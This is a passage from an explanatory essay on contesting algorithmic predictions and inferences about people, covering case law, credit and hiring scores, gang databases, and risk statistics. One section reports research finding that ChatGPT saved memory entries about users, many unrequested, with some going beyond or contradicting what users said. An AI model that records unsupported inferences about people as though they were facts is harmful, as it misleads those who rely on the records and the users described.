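Such a decision is lawful only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it rests on a contract or consent, the person can also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The ruling makes it harder for Dana's landlord to avoid these rules by having a letting agent approve whatever the score suggests, but it leaves open how closely the agent must follow the score for the rules to apply.

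*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person can learn before contesting a score. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check found she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

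This would help Dana find out, for instance, that a three-year-old address had raised her score, but not whether people with her score miss payments 30% of the time.

### Accurate scores in Canadian prisons

The Supreme Court of Canada has gone further, interpreting a duty to keep accurate information as a duty to check whether predictions work. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody knew whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

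Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges held that this duty covers the results of actuarial tools. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but kept using them without investigating those concerns. This failure breached the duty, even though Ewert had not proved that any of his own scores was wrong.

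The two dissenting judges thought the provision was about keeping proper records. On their reading, a file is accurate if it correctly reports the score a prisoner received. This is close to the position in *Nowak*, where the examiner's comments had to reflect what the examiner thought but did not have to be right.

The majority's reading handles unfalsifiable predictions better than a right of correction does, because it requires evidence about the tool rather than about one man's future. The remedy was modest, however. The court declared that the service had broken the law but did not order it to stop using the tools. Whether the service would have to stop depended on the results of further research.

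### What Americans can dispute

The main American law on reports about individuals is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It covers consumer reporting agencies, which include credit bureaus and many companies that screen tenants and job applicants. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an item in their file, the agency must reinvestigate, normally within 30 days, and delete or correct the item if it is wrong or the agency cannot verify it.

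This procedure suits records. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman who said that her credit report showed a growing debt although her card issuer had credited the fees and interest back to her. An investigator can settle that by looking at the account, but no similar investigation could settle whether someone has a 30% chance of missing a payment.

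The Act also exempts credit scores and other "risk scores or predictors" from an agency's general duty to disclose the information in people's files when they ask. Separate provisions let people obtain their credit scores and the main factors that lowered them. A person can dispute a wrong entry behind the score, but the Act gives no clear procedure for disputing a prediction that rests on correct entries.

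A score can still be miscalculated. According to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*, the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to people whose scores it had misreported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022. They did not have to show that they would have repaid their loans, because their complaint was that Equifax had given lenders the wrong numbers.

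The FCRA already sets expiry dates for some records. Agencies must generally drop unpaid debts after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, but federal law sets no limit for criminal convictions. A US screening company could therefore keep reporting Dana's fraud conviction, and using it in new scores, for the rest of her life unless state law prevented it.

### The case against Eightfold

A lawsuit against the hiring software company Eightfold AI may decide whether the FCRA covers predictions about job applicants. Two Californians, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed it in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled profiles of applicants and gave employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's "likelihood of success". According to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*, they also allege that the company inferred people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. They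 claim that Eightfold acted as a consumer reporting agency without the notices, consent and dispute procedures that the Act requires, and they do not need to prove that any score was biased or wrong.

Eightfold denies this. It says it does not "scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold argues that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide, according to the summary in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

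In 2024 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, interpreted the Act as covering algorithmic employment scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the Act itself did not change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion on 4 August 2026, and Mills (2026) wrote in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the question was still open on 1 October.

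If the plaintiffs won, applicants would be notified that a profile exists and have a chance to correct the facts in it. They might still be unable to see or dispute the score, because of the exception for "risk scores or predictors". TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter instead of courts. A procedure for disputing records is poorly suited to a forecast of success at work, which gives that view some support.

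### Proposals for testing and justifying predictions

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) observes that someone who learns their risk score was 0.73 still cannot verify it, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. To give people something more useful than an explanation, the paper proposes "evidentiary rights", particularly a right to submit changed inputs to a system and see whether the result changes. The company would not have to reveal its code.

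Dana could resubmit her application without the conviction. If her score fell from 30% to 18%, she would know how much the conviction had raised it. If it also fell when she changed only her age, she might have the beginnings of a discrimination claim. She would still not know whether either figure was right, because the test shows only how the system responds to changes in her application, and checking the figures would require evidence of how tenants behave.

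Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. He warns that these figures almost certainly reflect which cases people bring and do not show that access to evidence causes success. His coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such plaintiffs probably have better cases anyway.

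Mukundan and colleagues put the burden on the institution. An applicant may accept that an employer has the right employment history and still deny that it shows poor integrity, so correcting the record would not answer the objection. They propose a "Validity Case", a document that links each important claim about people to the evidence for it. It would have to address three kinds of validity:

| Kind of validity | What Dana's landlord would have to show |
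|---|---|
| Construct | Missed payments measure unreliability, and not late wages or bad bookkeeping |
| Internal | The pattern in the data is real and supports the landlord's interpretation of it |
| External | The pattern also holds for applicants like Dana, in her city and now |

If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to collect more, narrow the claim, withdraw it or reconsider the decisions it had affected. For example, the landlord might have to stop calling Dana "unreliable" but could keep the forecast of missed rent if he could justify using it. Dana would not have to prove anything about her character. This addresses unfalsifiability more directly than Stewart's proposal does, but it depends on someone competent reviewing the document.

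### Inferences about the past can be just as hard to contest

Dana may find it even harder to answer the claim that she wrote the anonymous posts. The forum may refuse to release its account records or may have deleted them, and she can hardly prove that she did not write the posts. The landlord could at least know in a year whether a tenant had paid, but he may never learn who wrote the posts. An inferred trait such as dishonesty is harder still to check, since no single event would confirm or refute it.

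This is a good objection to a special right for predictions alone. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly avoid it because the right they propose depends on how hard an inference is to verify, and so covers opinions as well as predictions. Mukundan and colleagues would require evidence for any consequential claim an institution infers about someone.

The objection fails against two of Matsumi and Solove's four problems. Refusing Dana a flat can prevent anyone from learning whether she would have paid, and charging her a higher rent can make her miss a payment. Neither decision can change who wrote the posts. These two problems justify some extra duties for predictions, such as tracking what happens to a random sample of people whom the system would have refused. The other two, unfalsifiability and fossilisation, justify safeguards for other inferences as well.

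### Can safeguards legitimise bad predictions?

A company that has filed a justification and set up a complaints form may find it easier to defend a prediction it should never have made. Stewart cites scholars who warn that formal accountability can become a ritual. The Wisconsin court's ruling on COMPAS may be an example, since it required a list of warnings about the scores but let judges keep consulting the scores. A right to contest also does not help people who never learn that a score affected them or who lack the time to complain.

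Some legislators prefer to prohibit certain predictions, as the EU did with predictions of crime based solely on a profile. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, which would prohibit employers from using automated systems for "predictive behavior analysis" of workers. Such a ban protects even workers who would never have complained. But a manager who may not use a score can still guess who is likely to cause trouble, and a guess leaves no calculation to examine.

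Safeguards are less likely to legitimise bad predictions if they can block a prediction from being used. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two requirements allow for this, because an accurate score can still fail them. A regulator would need the power to reject the supplier's justification before landlords started using the score. If Dana can only complain afterwards, the landlord will probably have let the flat to someone else before anyone rules on the complaint.

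## Whether records and inferences can be kept apart

A rule that sets a higher standard of evidence for inferences than for recorded facts works only if someone can tell the two apart. Courts have long faced this problem, because they traditionally expected ordinary witnesses to state facts and leave the conclusions to the jury.

### Facts and opinions in court

Under the traditional rule, a witness could say that a driver smelled of whisky and fell over twice, but not that he was drunk. Yet "smelled of whisky" is also a conclusion. The drafting committee's notes to *Rule 701. Opinion Testimony by Lay Witnesses* in the Federal Rules of Evidence describe the "practical impossibility" of settling by rule what a fact is, after a century of litigation over the same question in written pleadings. They also quote a court's list of things nobody can describe without drawing inferences, including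 identity, size, distance and the way someone behaved.

Rule 701 lets ordinary witnesses give an opinion if it rests on what they perceived, helps the jury and needs no specialist knowledge. For example, a witness with some experience may say that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes indicates a skull injury. In 2011 the committee deleted the word "inference" from the rule because "opinion" already covered it and courts had never based a decision on the difference between them.

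These tests depend on where an opinion came from, and the committee trusted lawyers to bring out the details behind it. A lawyer has a reason to do so because a detailed account is more convincing than a bare assertion, and cross-examination can expose missing details. A landlord reading a report about Dana has no opposing lawyer to point out what is missing.

### *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) concerned a Navy training plane that crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, alleging that a fuel system fault had cut the engine's power, while the manufacturer blamed the pilots.

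A Navy investigator wrote a report with separate headings for "finding of fact" and "opinions". Under "opinions", he wrote that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from other aircraft. The hearsay rule normally bars a report whose writer does not testify, but an exception covers public reports "setting forth" factual findings from an official investigation. The trial judge let the jury read the investigator's conclusion, and the jury found for the manufacturer. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the exception did not cover opinions.

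The Supreme Court held that the exception can cover conclusions, for four reasons:

- Lawyers commonly use "finding of fact" to mean a conclusion that someone has reasonably inferred from evidence.
- The exception admits reports that contain factual findings. It does not divide the contents of a report into facts and opinions.
- The real safeguard is trustworthiness. A judge must exclude any untrustworthy part of a report, however factual it sounds, and can consider how promptly the investigator worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing and whether they had a motive for bias.
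- The difference between fact and opinion is at best one of degree.

The investigator's headings illustrate the last reason. He listed as a fact that the engine was running at reduced power when the plane hit the ground. Both pilots were dead, so he had presumably inferred this from the wreckage.

The decision gives only limited support to a single standard. It settled what a jury may read in a trial where the other side can attack the report, but it did not hold that a conclusion deserves as much weight as an observation. Prosecutors also cannot use this exception against a defendant.

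The trial also showed how a conclusion can lose its qualifications. The investigator had added that a loss of engine power remained possible, but the judge deleted that paragraph for reasons not given in the trial record. The jury read that nobody could determine exactly what had happened, but not that the investigator still considered the families' explanation possible.

### Judgments inside records

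An arrest record shows that the police arrested someone, usually because an officer suspected an offence. A medical record shows that a doctor made a diagnosis, which is an interpretation of symptoms and test results. The hearsay exception for business records mentions "opinions" and "diagnoses". Even Dana's conviction contains a judgment, because a court had to conclude that she had committed fraud. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive allows for this overlap by requiring police to separate facts from personal assessments only "as far as possible".

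A record can become less accurate each time someone copies it. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) examined a database that police forces across the state used to share information about suspected gang members. According to one entry, a man had admitted during jail booking that he was in a gang, and he had been arrested for an offence "consistent with gang activity". The files behind the entry showed that he had denied being in a gang and had been arrested for resisting arrest.

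The auditor checked 563 of the reasons police had entered for listing 100 people and found inadequate support for 131. Police lacked adequate support for listing 13 of the 100 people at all. These figures are not error rates, because a missing document does not prove that an entry was false. According to the database, 42 people were less than a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members".

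Police officials told the auditor that an entry had little effect on anyone because it only pointed to source documents. Under the database's policy, nobody should use an entry as a statement of fact in an official report or to screen job applicants. But the auditor found at least four appeal cases that cited the database to support expert opinions about gang membership, and three agencies that admitted using it for employment or military screening.

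### A "verified" gang member

The First Circuit's *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022) shows how much such a label can matter. Cristian Diaz Ortiz came to the United States from El Salvador at 16. He asked for asylum, saying that MS-13 gang members had beaten him and threatened to kill him because of his evangelical Christian faith. The government responded with documents from a Boston police database that described him as a "verified" member of MS-13.

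The database used a points system. Contact with a known gang member or associate was worth two points, and anyone with ten points counted as a member. Diaz Ortiz had 21 points from nine encounters:

(8 × 2) + 5 = 21

He was once sitting on stadium benches after hours with other teenagers. He received the five points because a student whom school police considered a gang member walked over to a group he was in. None of the reports showed him taking part in a crime. The only "weapon" they recorded him carrying was a bicycle chain with a padlock.

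Diaz Ortiz had testified that a Christian could not belong to MS-13. The immigration judge reasoned from this that because he probably did belong to MS-13, he was probably not a Christian. The judge therefore disbelieved his account of persecution and refused him asylum. An appeal board agreed, and according to Diaz Ortiz's lawyers, the government deported him in 2019.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered new proceedings in 2022. It distinguished the officers' first-hand reports, most of which Diaz Ortiz did not dispute, from the classification the police had built on them. The record contained no explanation of how the police had chosen the points or the threshold.

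The court also found that several reports called his companions gang members because the same database said so. When an expert criticised the evidence, the appeal board used the companions' labels to defend his label. One mistaken label could lead to others, since five recorded contacts with a wrongly labelled person were enough to make someone else a "member". Under a rule the police have since changed, reports of such encounters are no longer enough on their own.

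The case suggests that people can separate observations from assessments, at least roughly, when the observations still exist. The judges could count the encounters and read what had happened at each because the government had filed the reports along with the label "verified". If it had filed only the label, they would have had much less to examine.

### Language models and arbitrary facts

A language model generates true and invented statements about people by the same process, so the wording does not reveal when a source is missing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates, each of which looked like it had been copied from a register.

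Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already given a mathematical reason for errors of this kind. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a general rule. Their example is who ate what for lunch, and where, but birthdays are similar. Under certain assumptions, and with high probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

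Here, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement, and "calibration" means that statements appear in the model's output about as often as similar statements appear in its training text. The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as false possibilities increasingly outnumber true ones.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a person's birthday that no other statement gives. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would give birthdays missing from the first 1,000. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its own statements will also give birthdays that were not in its training data. Nearly all of those statements will be false, because each person has 364 possible wrong dates and one right one.

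The result applies to models after their first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and Vempala say that later training can reduce hallucinations but make models somewhat less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear often in its training data, or facts that follow a rule, such as arithmetic results.

This probably makes the problem worse for private individuals. Thousands of pages may give a president's date of birth, but Dana's conviction might appear in a single local news story. A model's output about her is more likely to contain invented details, and readers are less likely to notice them.

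Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They showed that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if used to sort valid ones from errors. They also explained that guessing survives later training because most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than "I don't know" would earn.

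Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They defined innovation as producing statements outside the training data. If the training data contain only truths, every hallucination must involve innovation. They proved that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not prevent this if the model still innovates.

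This proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't show that only copying is safe. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but much less so for claims that other facts make more or less likely. For example, a model can reasonably infer that Dana is alive from a report that she signed a lease yesterday.

There are also ways to detect an invented statement. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays, which showed that it was guessing, although no single answer would have shown this. Kalai and Vempala see their result as a reason to have models look up facts in a database when they answer. If the landlord's system retrieves the register entry and copies it correctly, the statement has a source that he can check.

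### What assistants remember about their users

AI assistants can also store inferences about people and use them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 65 users, who donated copies of their data. Only 4% of the entries followed a request to remember something, as far as the researchers could tell from words such as "remember" and "save". About half contained psychological information, such as a user's wishes, beliefs or fears.

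The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, compare each entry with the user's history:

| How well the history supported the entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

About 23% of the entries, or roughly 470, therefore went beyond what the history stated. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been looking for a present for a friend. The saved entry looks the same as one that records a user's own words.

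Two of the researchers rated 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some entries it marked as unsupported may have come from uploaded files it could not see, which would make the 77% too low. But the figure could also be too high, because the history included earlier memory entries. If ChatGPT saved a guess and later repeated it, GPT-4o could count the second entry as directly stated. Dash and colleagues think earlier memories may influence later ones.

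### How storage hides uncertainty

Suppose the landlord's system estimates a 60% chance that Dana wrote the anonymous forum posts about a dispute over unpaid rent. It saves "Dana wrote the forum posts" without the 60%. A month later, a second program reads the entry and calculates a 70% chance that she owes her current landlord rent if she wrote the posts. It reports the 70% without that condition.

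The probability that she wrote the posts and owes rent is only:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

Dana might also owe rent without having written the posts. If there is a 5% chance of that when someone else wrote them, the full probability that she owes rent is:

0.42 + (0.40 × 0.05) = 0.44

The claim that she owes rent does not meet the balance of probabilities, but the report gives it a 70% chance of being true. If the system saves this claim as a fact too, and draws another conclusion that is 70% likely if she owes rent, the report will again show 70%, although the probability that all three claims are true is about 29%.

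Mr Justice Mostyn avoided this mistake in *Re D* because he could examine both steps of the argument, but the second program receives only the saved entry. Testing each program separately might not reveal the problem, since the first could be right in 60% of such cases and the second in 70% of cases where the author is known.

### Rules for a difference of degree

The law can treat facts and inferences differently even if they differ only by degree. Speeds also differ by degree, and speed limits work because drivers and police can measure speed. A rule about inferences similarly needs a record of where each part of a statement came from, so that readers can tell what a source confirms from what someone has added.

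| Entry | What a source can confirm | The judgment it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's conviction | A court convicted her in 2021 | She committed fraud |
| An arrest | Police arrested the person | The person may have committed an offence |
| A diagnosis | A doctor diagnosed the illness | The patient has the illness |
| "Verified" gang member | Officers saw him with certain teenagers | He belongs to MS-13 |
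| "User likes Nirvana" | The user asked for similar bands | The user likes Nirvana |

Some judgments in the last column deserve more suspicion than others. A criminal court can convict Dana only if the evidence meets the highest standard of proof, whereas nobody explained why ten points should make someone a gang member. A rule could therefore consider who made a judgment and how they tested it, much as the Supreme Court's trustworthiness test does.

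Any tagging method would have to keep the source of each statement, any probability or caveat attached to it, and a record of which later conclusions depend on it. Then, if Dana shows that someone else wrote the posts, the system can find the claim that she owes rent and recalculate it. The same links would show when two entries that seem to confirm each other come from one source, as some of the Boston gang labels may have.

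A link to the source is not enough if nobody follows it, as happened with CalGang. Someone has to check that the document exists and supports the entry, and the reader has to see the result. References that a language model writes need particular care because the model can invent them too. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases. References are safer when the software that retrieves the document attaches them.

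Some statements cannot be traced to a source, especially those that a model produces from its training text alone. A cautious rule would treat them as inferences, however factual they sound. Under that rule, "Dana has a fraud conviction" would count as an inference until the system found the entry in the court register and confirmed that it referred to her.

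## Whether a rate measured in a group applies to one person

Dana's 30% came from data on other tenants, even if the system keeps a perfect record of its source. Eric Loomis objected that his COMPAS score was also based on data about other people, and the Wisconsin court responded with a warning to judges. Psychologists and statisticians have argued since 2007 about whether this objection has a mathematical basis.

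### Hart, Michie and Cooke's margins of error

The argument is about actuarial risk assessment instruments, which use a fixed formula to place offenders in risk categories. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, has nine categories. In a follow-up of 618 violent offenders, 192 committed another violent act, including 41 of the 116 offenders (35%) in the fifth category.

In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke published an article claiming that rates measured in groups are "virtually meaningless" for individuals. They replied to their critics in *Authors' reply* (2007), where they framed the question as how precisely instruments built from group data estimate risk in individual cases.

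Their answer relied on a formula that Wilson published in 1927 for a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. If θ is the observed rate and n is the number of people in the sample, Wilson's interval is:

(θ + z²/2n ± z√(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

At an observed rate of 50%, this simplifies to 0.5 ± 0.98/√(n + 3.84).

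| n | 95% interval at an observed rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% |
| 100 | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 10 | 23.7% to 76.3% |
| 1 | 5.5% to 94.5% |

Hart and colleagues calculated the margin of error for a group by setting n to the number of people in the category. For an individual, they kept the category's rate but set n to 1. For the fifth category, this gave a range of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for each person in it. They concluded that a court could be 95% certain only that an offender's probability of violence was between 3% and 91%.

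### What the calculation for one person measures

Hart and colleagues' playing-card example shows what is wrong with this. A player draws one card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond. Wilson's formula with n = 1 gives an interval of 12% to 99%, but the player's chance of winning is exactly 75%, because 39 of the 52 cards are not diamonds. Only the result of the draw is uncertain, and Dawid (2014) points out in *On Individual Risk* that no confidence interval usefully describes something that can only be a win or a loss.

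Hanson and Howard had made a similar objection in 2010. A person either reoffends or does not, so a range meant to cover 95% of the possible outcomes has to include both 0 and 1 unless the probability is very low or very high. A test that divided offenders into a group with a 94% chance of reoffending and a group with a 6% chance would be extremely useful to courts, yet the range would run from 0 to 1 for every offender in both groups.

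Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, also found several mathematical errors. In Wilson's formula, n is the number of people with observed outcomes. With n = 1, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, so it cannot be 35%. The formula also uses an approximation that is inaccurate for very small samples. If the true risk is 20%, a "95%" interval based on one observation contains it only 80% of the time. Most importantly, the formula estimates the group's rate whatever the value of n, so reducing n does not produce an estimate of one member's risk.

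However, Imrey and Dawid show that data of this kind cannot reveal each offender's risk at all, because each offender contributes only one outcome. They compare two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does and a 16% chance that neither does. Researchers could tell the populations apart only by observing the same people several times, not by taking a larger sample.

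So Hart and colleagues had no grounds for calling the margin of error for an individual enormous, and a defender of the instruments could not justify calling it small either.

The dispute ran together three questions:

- How well do researchers know the group's rate? More data can answer this. If 13,000 of 100,000 offenders reoffended, the interval would be 12.8% to 13.2%.
- Does this person belong in that group, or in another group with a different rate?
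- Does the person have a true probability of their own, which may differ from the group's rate?

### How much people in one risk group differ

In *Closer than they appear*, Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2021) used records of about 463,000 arrests in Kentucky after which the person was released before trial. In 20.7% of these cases, the person missed at least one court date. Many people appeared in the data more than once, so the researchers could estimate how much individuals differed in ways that age, criminal record and the other recorded factors did not explain.

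In an earlier reply to Hart and colleagues, Scurich and John (2012) also produced intervals for individuals. Lum and colleagues object that Scurich and John assumed everyone in a risk group had the same probability, which is the point in dispute.

Kentucky's risk tool divided people into six groups. The share who missed court rose from 8% in the lowest group to 36% in the top two, so the scores clearly had predictive value. But people within each group varied widely. Lum and colleagues estimated that a person's own probability of missing court fell within the range for their assigned group only about 25% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because some ranges are only a few percentage points wide and a near miss counts as a miss. More seriously, someone placed in the highest group had a 17% chance of belonging in one of the lowest three, based on their own probability.

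More observations of each person would narrow the interval only slowly. For a typical person, narrowing it to 10 percentage points would take about 100 releases. These estimates assume that a person's unexplained tendency to miss court stays the same over time. Lum and colleagues expect that individuals would look even harder to tell apart without this assumption.

The scores can still be useful for decisions about individuals, even if tenants with the same score have different risks. Suppose that half the tenants with Dana's score have a 10% chance of missing a payment and the other half have a 50% chance. If the landlord cannot tell which half she is in, he should still expect 30 missed payments from every 100 such tenants. The threshold formula therefore gives the same result as it would if all of them had a 30% chance.

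The variation matters if he could easily find out more about her, or if he thinks it unjust to refuse someone whose own chance is 10%. Lum and colleagues imagine a judge with the second concern, who might jail everyone in a group if each member had a 35% chance of missing court, but release them all if a quarter of the group had a chance below 20%.

### Dana in two groups

Knowing a group's rate precisely does not show that it is the right group. Suppose the landlord's supplier has these figures:

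| Group that includes Dana | Tenants | Missed a payment | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her age, in her city | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 13.5% to 16.6% |
| Fraud conviction | 200 | 90 | 45% | 38.3% to 51.9% |
| Her age, in her city, fraud conviction | 4 | 1 | 25% | 4.6% to 69.9% |

Dana belongs to both large groups, but their intervals do not come close to overlapping. Restricting the data to people in both groups leaves four, too few to learn much from. Adding her job and her rent would leave only Dana. The data give a rate for every group but do not show which group's rate to use for her, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

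Dawid examines two ways of connecting groups with individuals. The more familiar one applies a group's rate to a member. If probability is defined as frequency, this is justified only when the members are alike in every relevant respect, like repeated tosses of one coin. Defining probability as a degree of belief allows a weaker condition called exchangeability, which means having no reason to distinguish between the members. A landlord who knows only that 30% of such applicants miss a payment can reasonably give Dana a 30% chance of missing one. When he learns about her conviction, he has a reason to distinguish her from the others.

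Dawid sees little evidence that more information would make the figure settle at her true risk. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, even the probability of heads might become 0 or 1.

The other approach begins with forecasts for individuals, wherever they come from, and tests them against groups. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Her forecasts are calibrated over all days, but not over the odd-numbered days alone. Dawid's strictest test requires calibration on every set of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must converge as the sequence continues.

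This result is striking because the forecasters must agree even without any assumption about true probabilities. Its relevance to Dana is limited, because the agreement holds only in the long run and either forecaster could change her figure and still pass. No general method can guarantee a pass, and a forecaster with more information about her may properly give a different figure.

Dawid concludes that a person's risk is always relative to the information someone uses to assess it. He writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things". He would judge a forecaster by how well their past forecasts matched events. He also suggests that a statute could specify which characteristics a risk assessment should use. This would stop each supplier from choosing a different group for Dana, though it would not establish which group is right.

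### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several machine learning models can be equally accurate overall but give very different predictions for many of the same people. This is called predictive multiplicity, and *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) calls it the reference class problem "at scale".

Suppose the landlord can buy either of two models. Model A looks only at whether applicants have a conviction and Model B only at whether they have a low income. The supplier tests both on 1,000 tenants, with 250 in each row of this table:

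| Tenants | Share who miss a payment | Model A | Model B | Both models after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conviction, higher income | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Conviction, higher income | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| No conviction, low income | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Conviction, low income | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. For example, 40% of the 500 tenants to whom Model A gives a 40% chance of missing a payment do miss one. The models are also equally accurate by the usual measure, with a Brier score of 0.20 each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

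Dana has a conviction and a higher income, so her estimated risk is 40% under Model A and 20% under Model B. If the landlord counts only his own losses and refuses anyone above 23%, whether she gets the flat depends on which model he bought.

### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed that nobody has to accept a stalemate like this. If two models disagree about many people, the disagreement itself shows where at least one of them is wrong. Their procedure works as follows:

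1. Find everyone for whom the models' predictions differ by more than a chosen margin, such as 5 percentage points. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share of the population, such as 1%.
2. Divide these people into those to whom Model A gives the higher probability and those to whom Model B does.
3. Measure how often the outcome occurred in each set, using fresh data on which nobody trained either model.
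4. Compare the measured rates with each model's average predictions. Find the largest error, counting both the size of the set and the square of the gap.
5. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in that set by the average error, and start again.

In the example, the models disagree about 500 tenants. Among the 250 with a conviction and a higher income, Model A predicts 40%, Model B predicts 20% and the measured rate is 30%. They are equally wrong about the other 250, so it does not matter which error the procedure corrects first. Suppose it lowers Model A's prediction for tenants like Dana to 30%. This improves Model A's Brier score by the set's share of the population times the squared gap:

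0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025

Three more corrections bring the models into complete agreement, each with a Brier score of 0.195. Dana's figure is now 30% on both.

The process has to end because every correction reduces a squared error that cannot fall below zero. If α is the share of people on whom the models may still disagree and ε is the margin, Roth and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is at most:

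(sum of the two starting Brier scores) × 16 / (αε²)

With the settings above, that is 0.4 × 16 / (0.01 × 0.05²) = 256,000, although this example needs only four. The amount of data required depends on α and ε but not on how complicated the models are.

Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. The first and last rows of the table show why. Both models predicted a 20% chance of a missed payment for tenants with no conviction and a higher income, but only 10% of these tenants miss one. The models never disagreed about them, so the procedure never checked their scores. The reconciled models are more accurate than the originals but no longer calibrated, because everyone they score at 20% now comes from the first row.

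Reconciliation also needs outcomes for the people about whom the models disagree, and landlords have none for the applicants they refused.

### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

A stricter form of calibration would catch the errors that reconciliation missed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 under the name multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group S on a chosen list:

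P(Y = 1 | score = p, person in S) = p

In practice, the equation has to hold only approximately, and only where there are enough people to check it. Suppose the list contains tenants with a conviction, tenants without one, tenants with a low income and tenants with a higher income. Model A fails because half of the low-income tenants to whom it gives 40% miss a payment. On these data, only a model that gives the four rows 10%, 30%, 30% and 50% would pass.

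This guarantees that Dana's score is not far off for the listed groups she belongs to. It does not establish her own chance of missing a payment, because two multicalibrated models can still give her different scores. For example, half the tenants with a conviction and a higher income might have savings and a 10% chance of missing a payment, while the other half have no savings and a 50% chance. If the list does not include savings, a model that gives all of these tenants 30% is multicalibrated, and so is one that gives 10% to those with savings and 50% to the rest.

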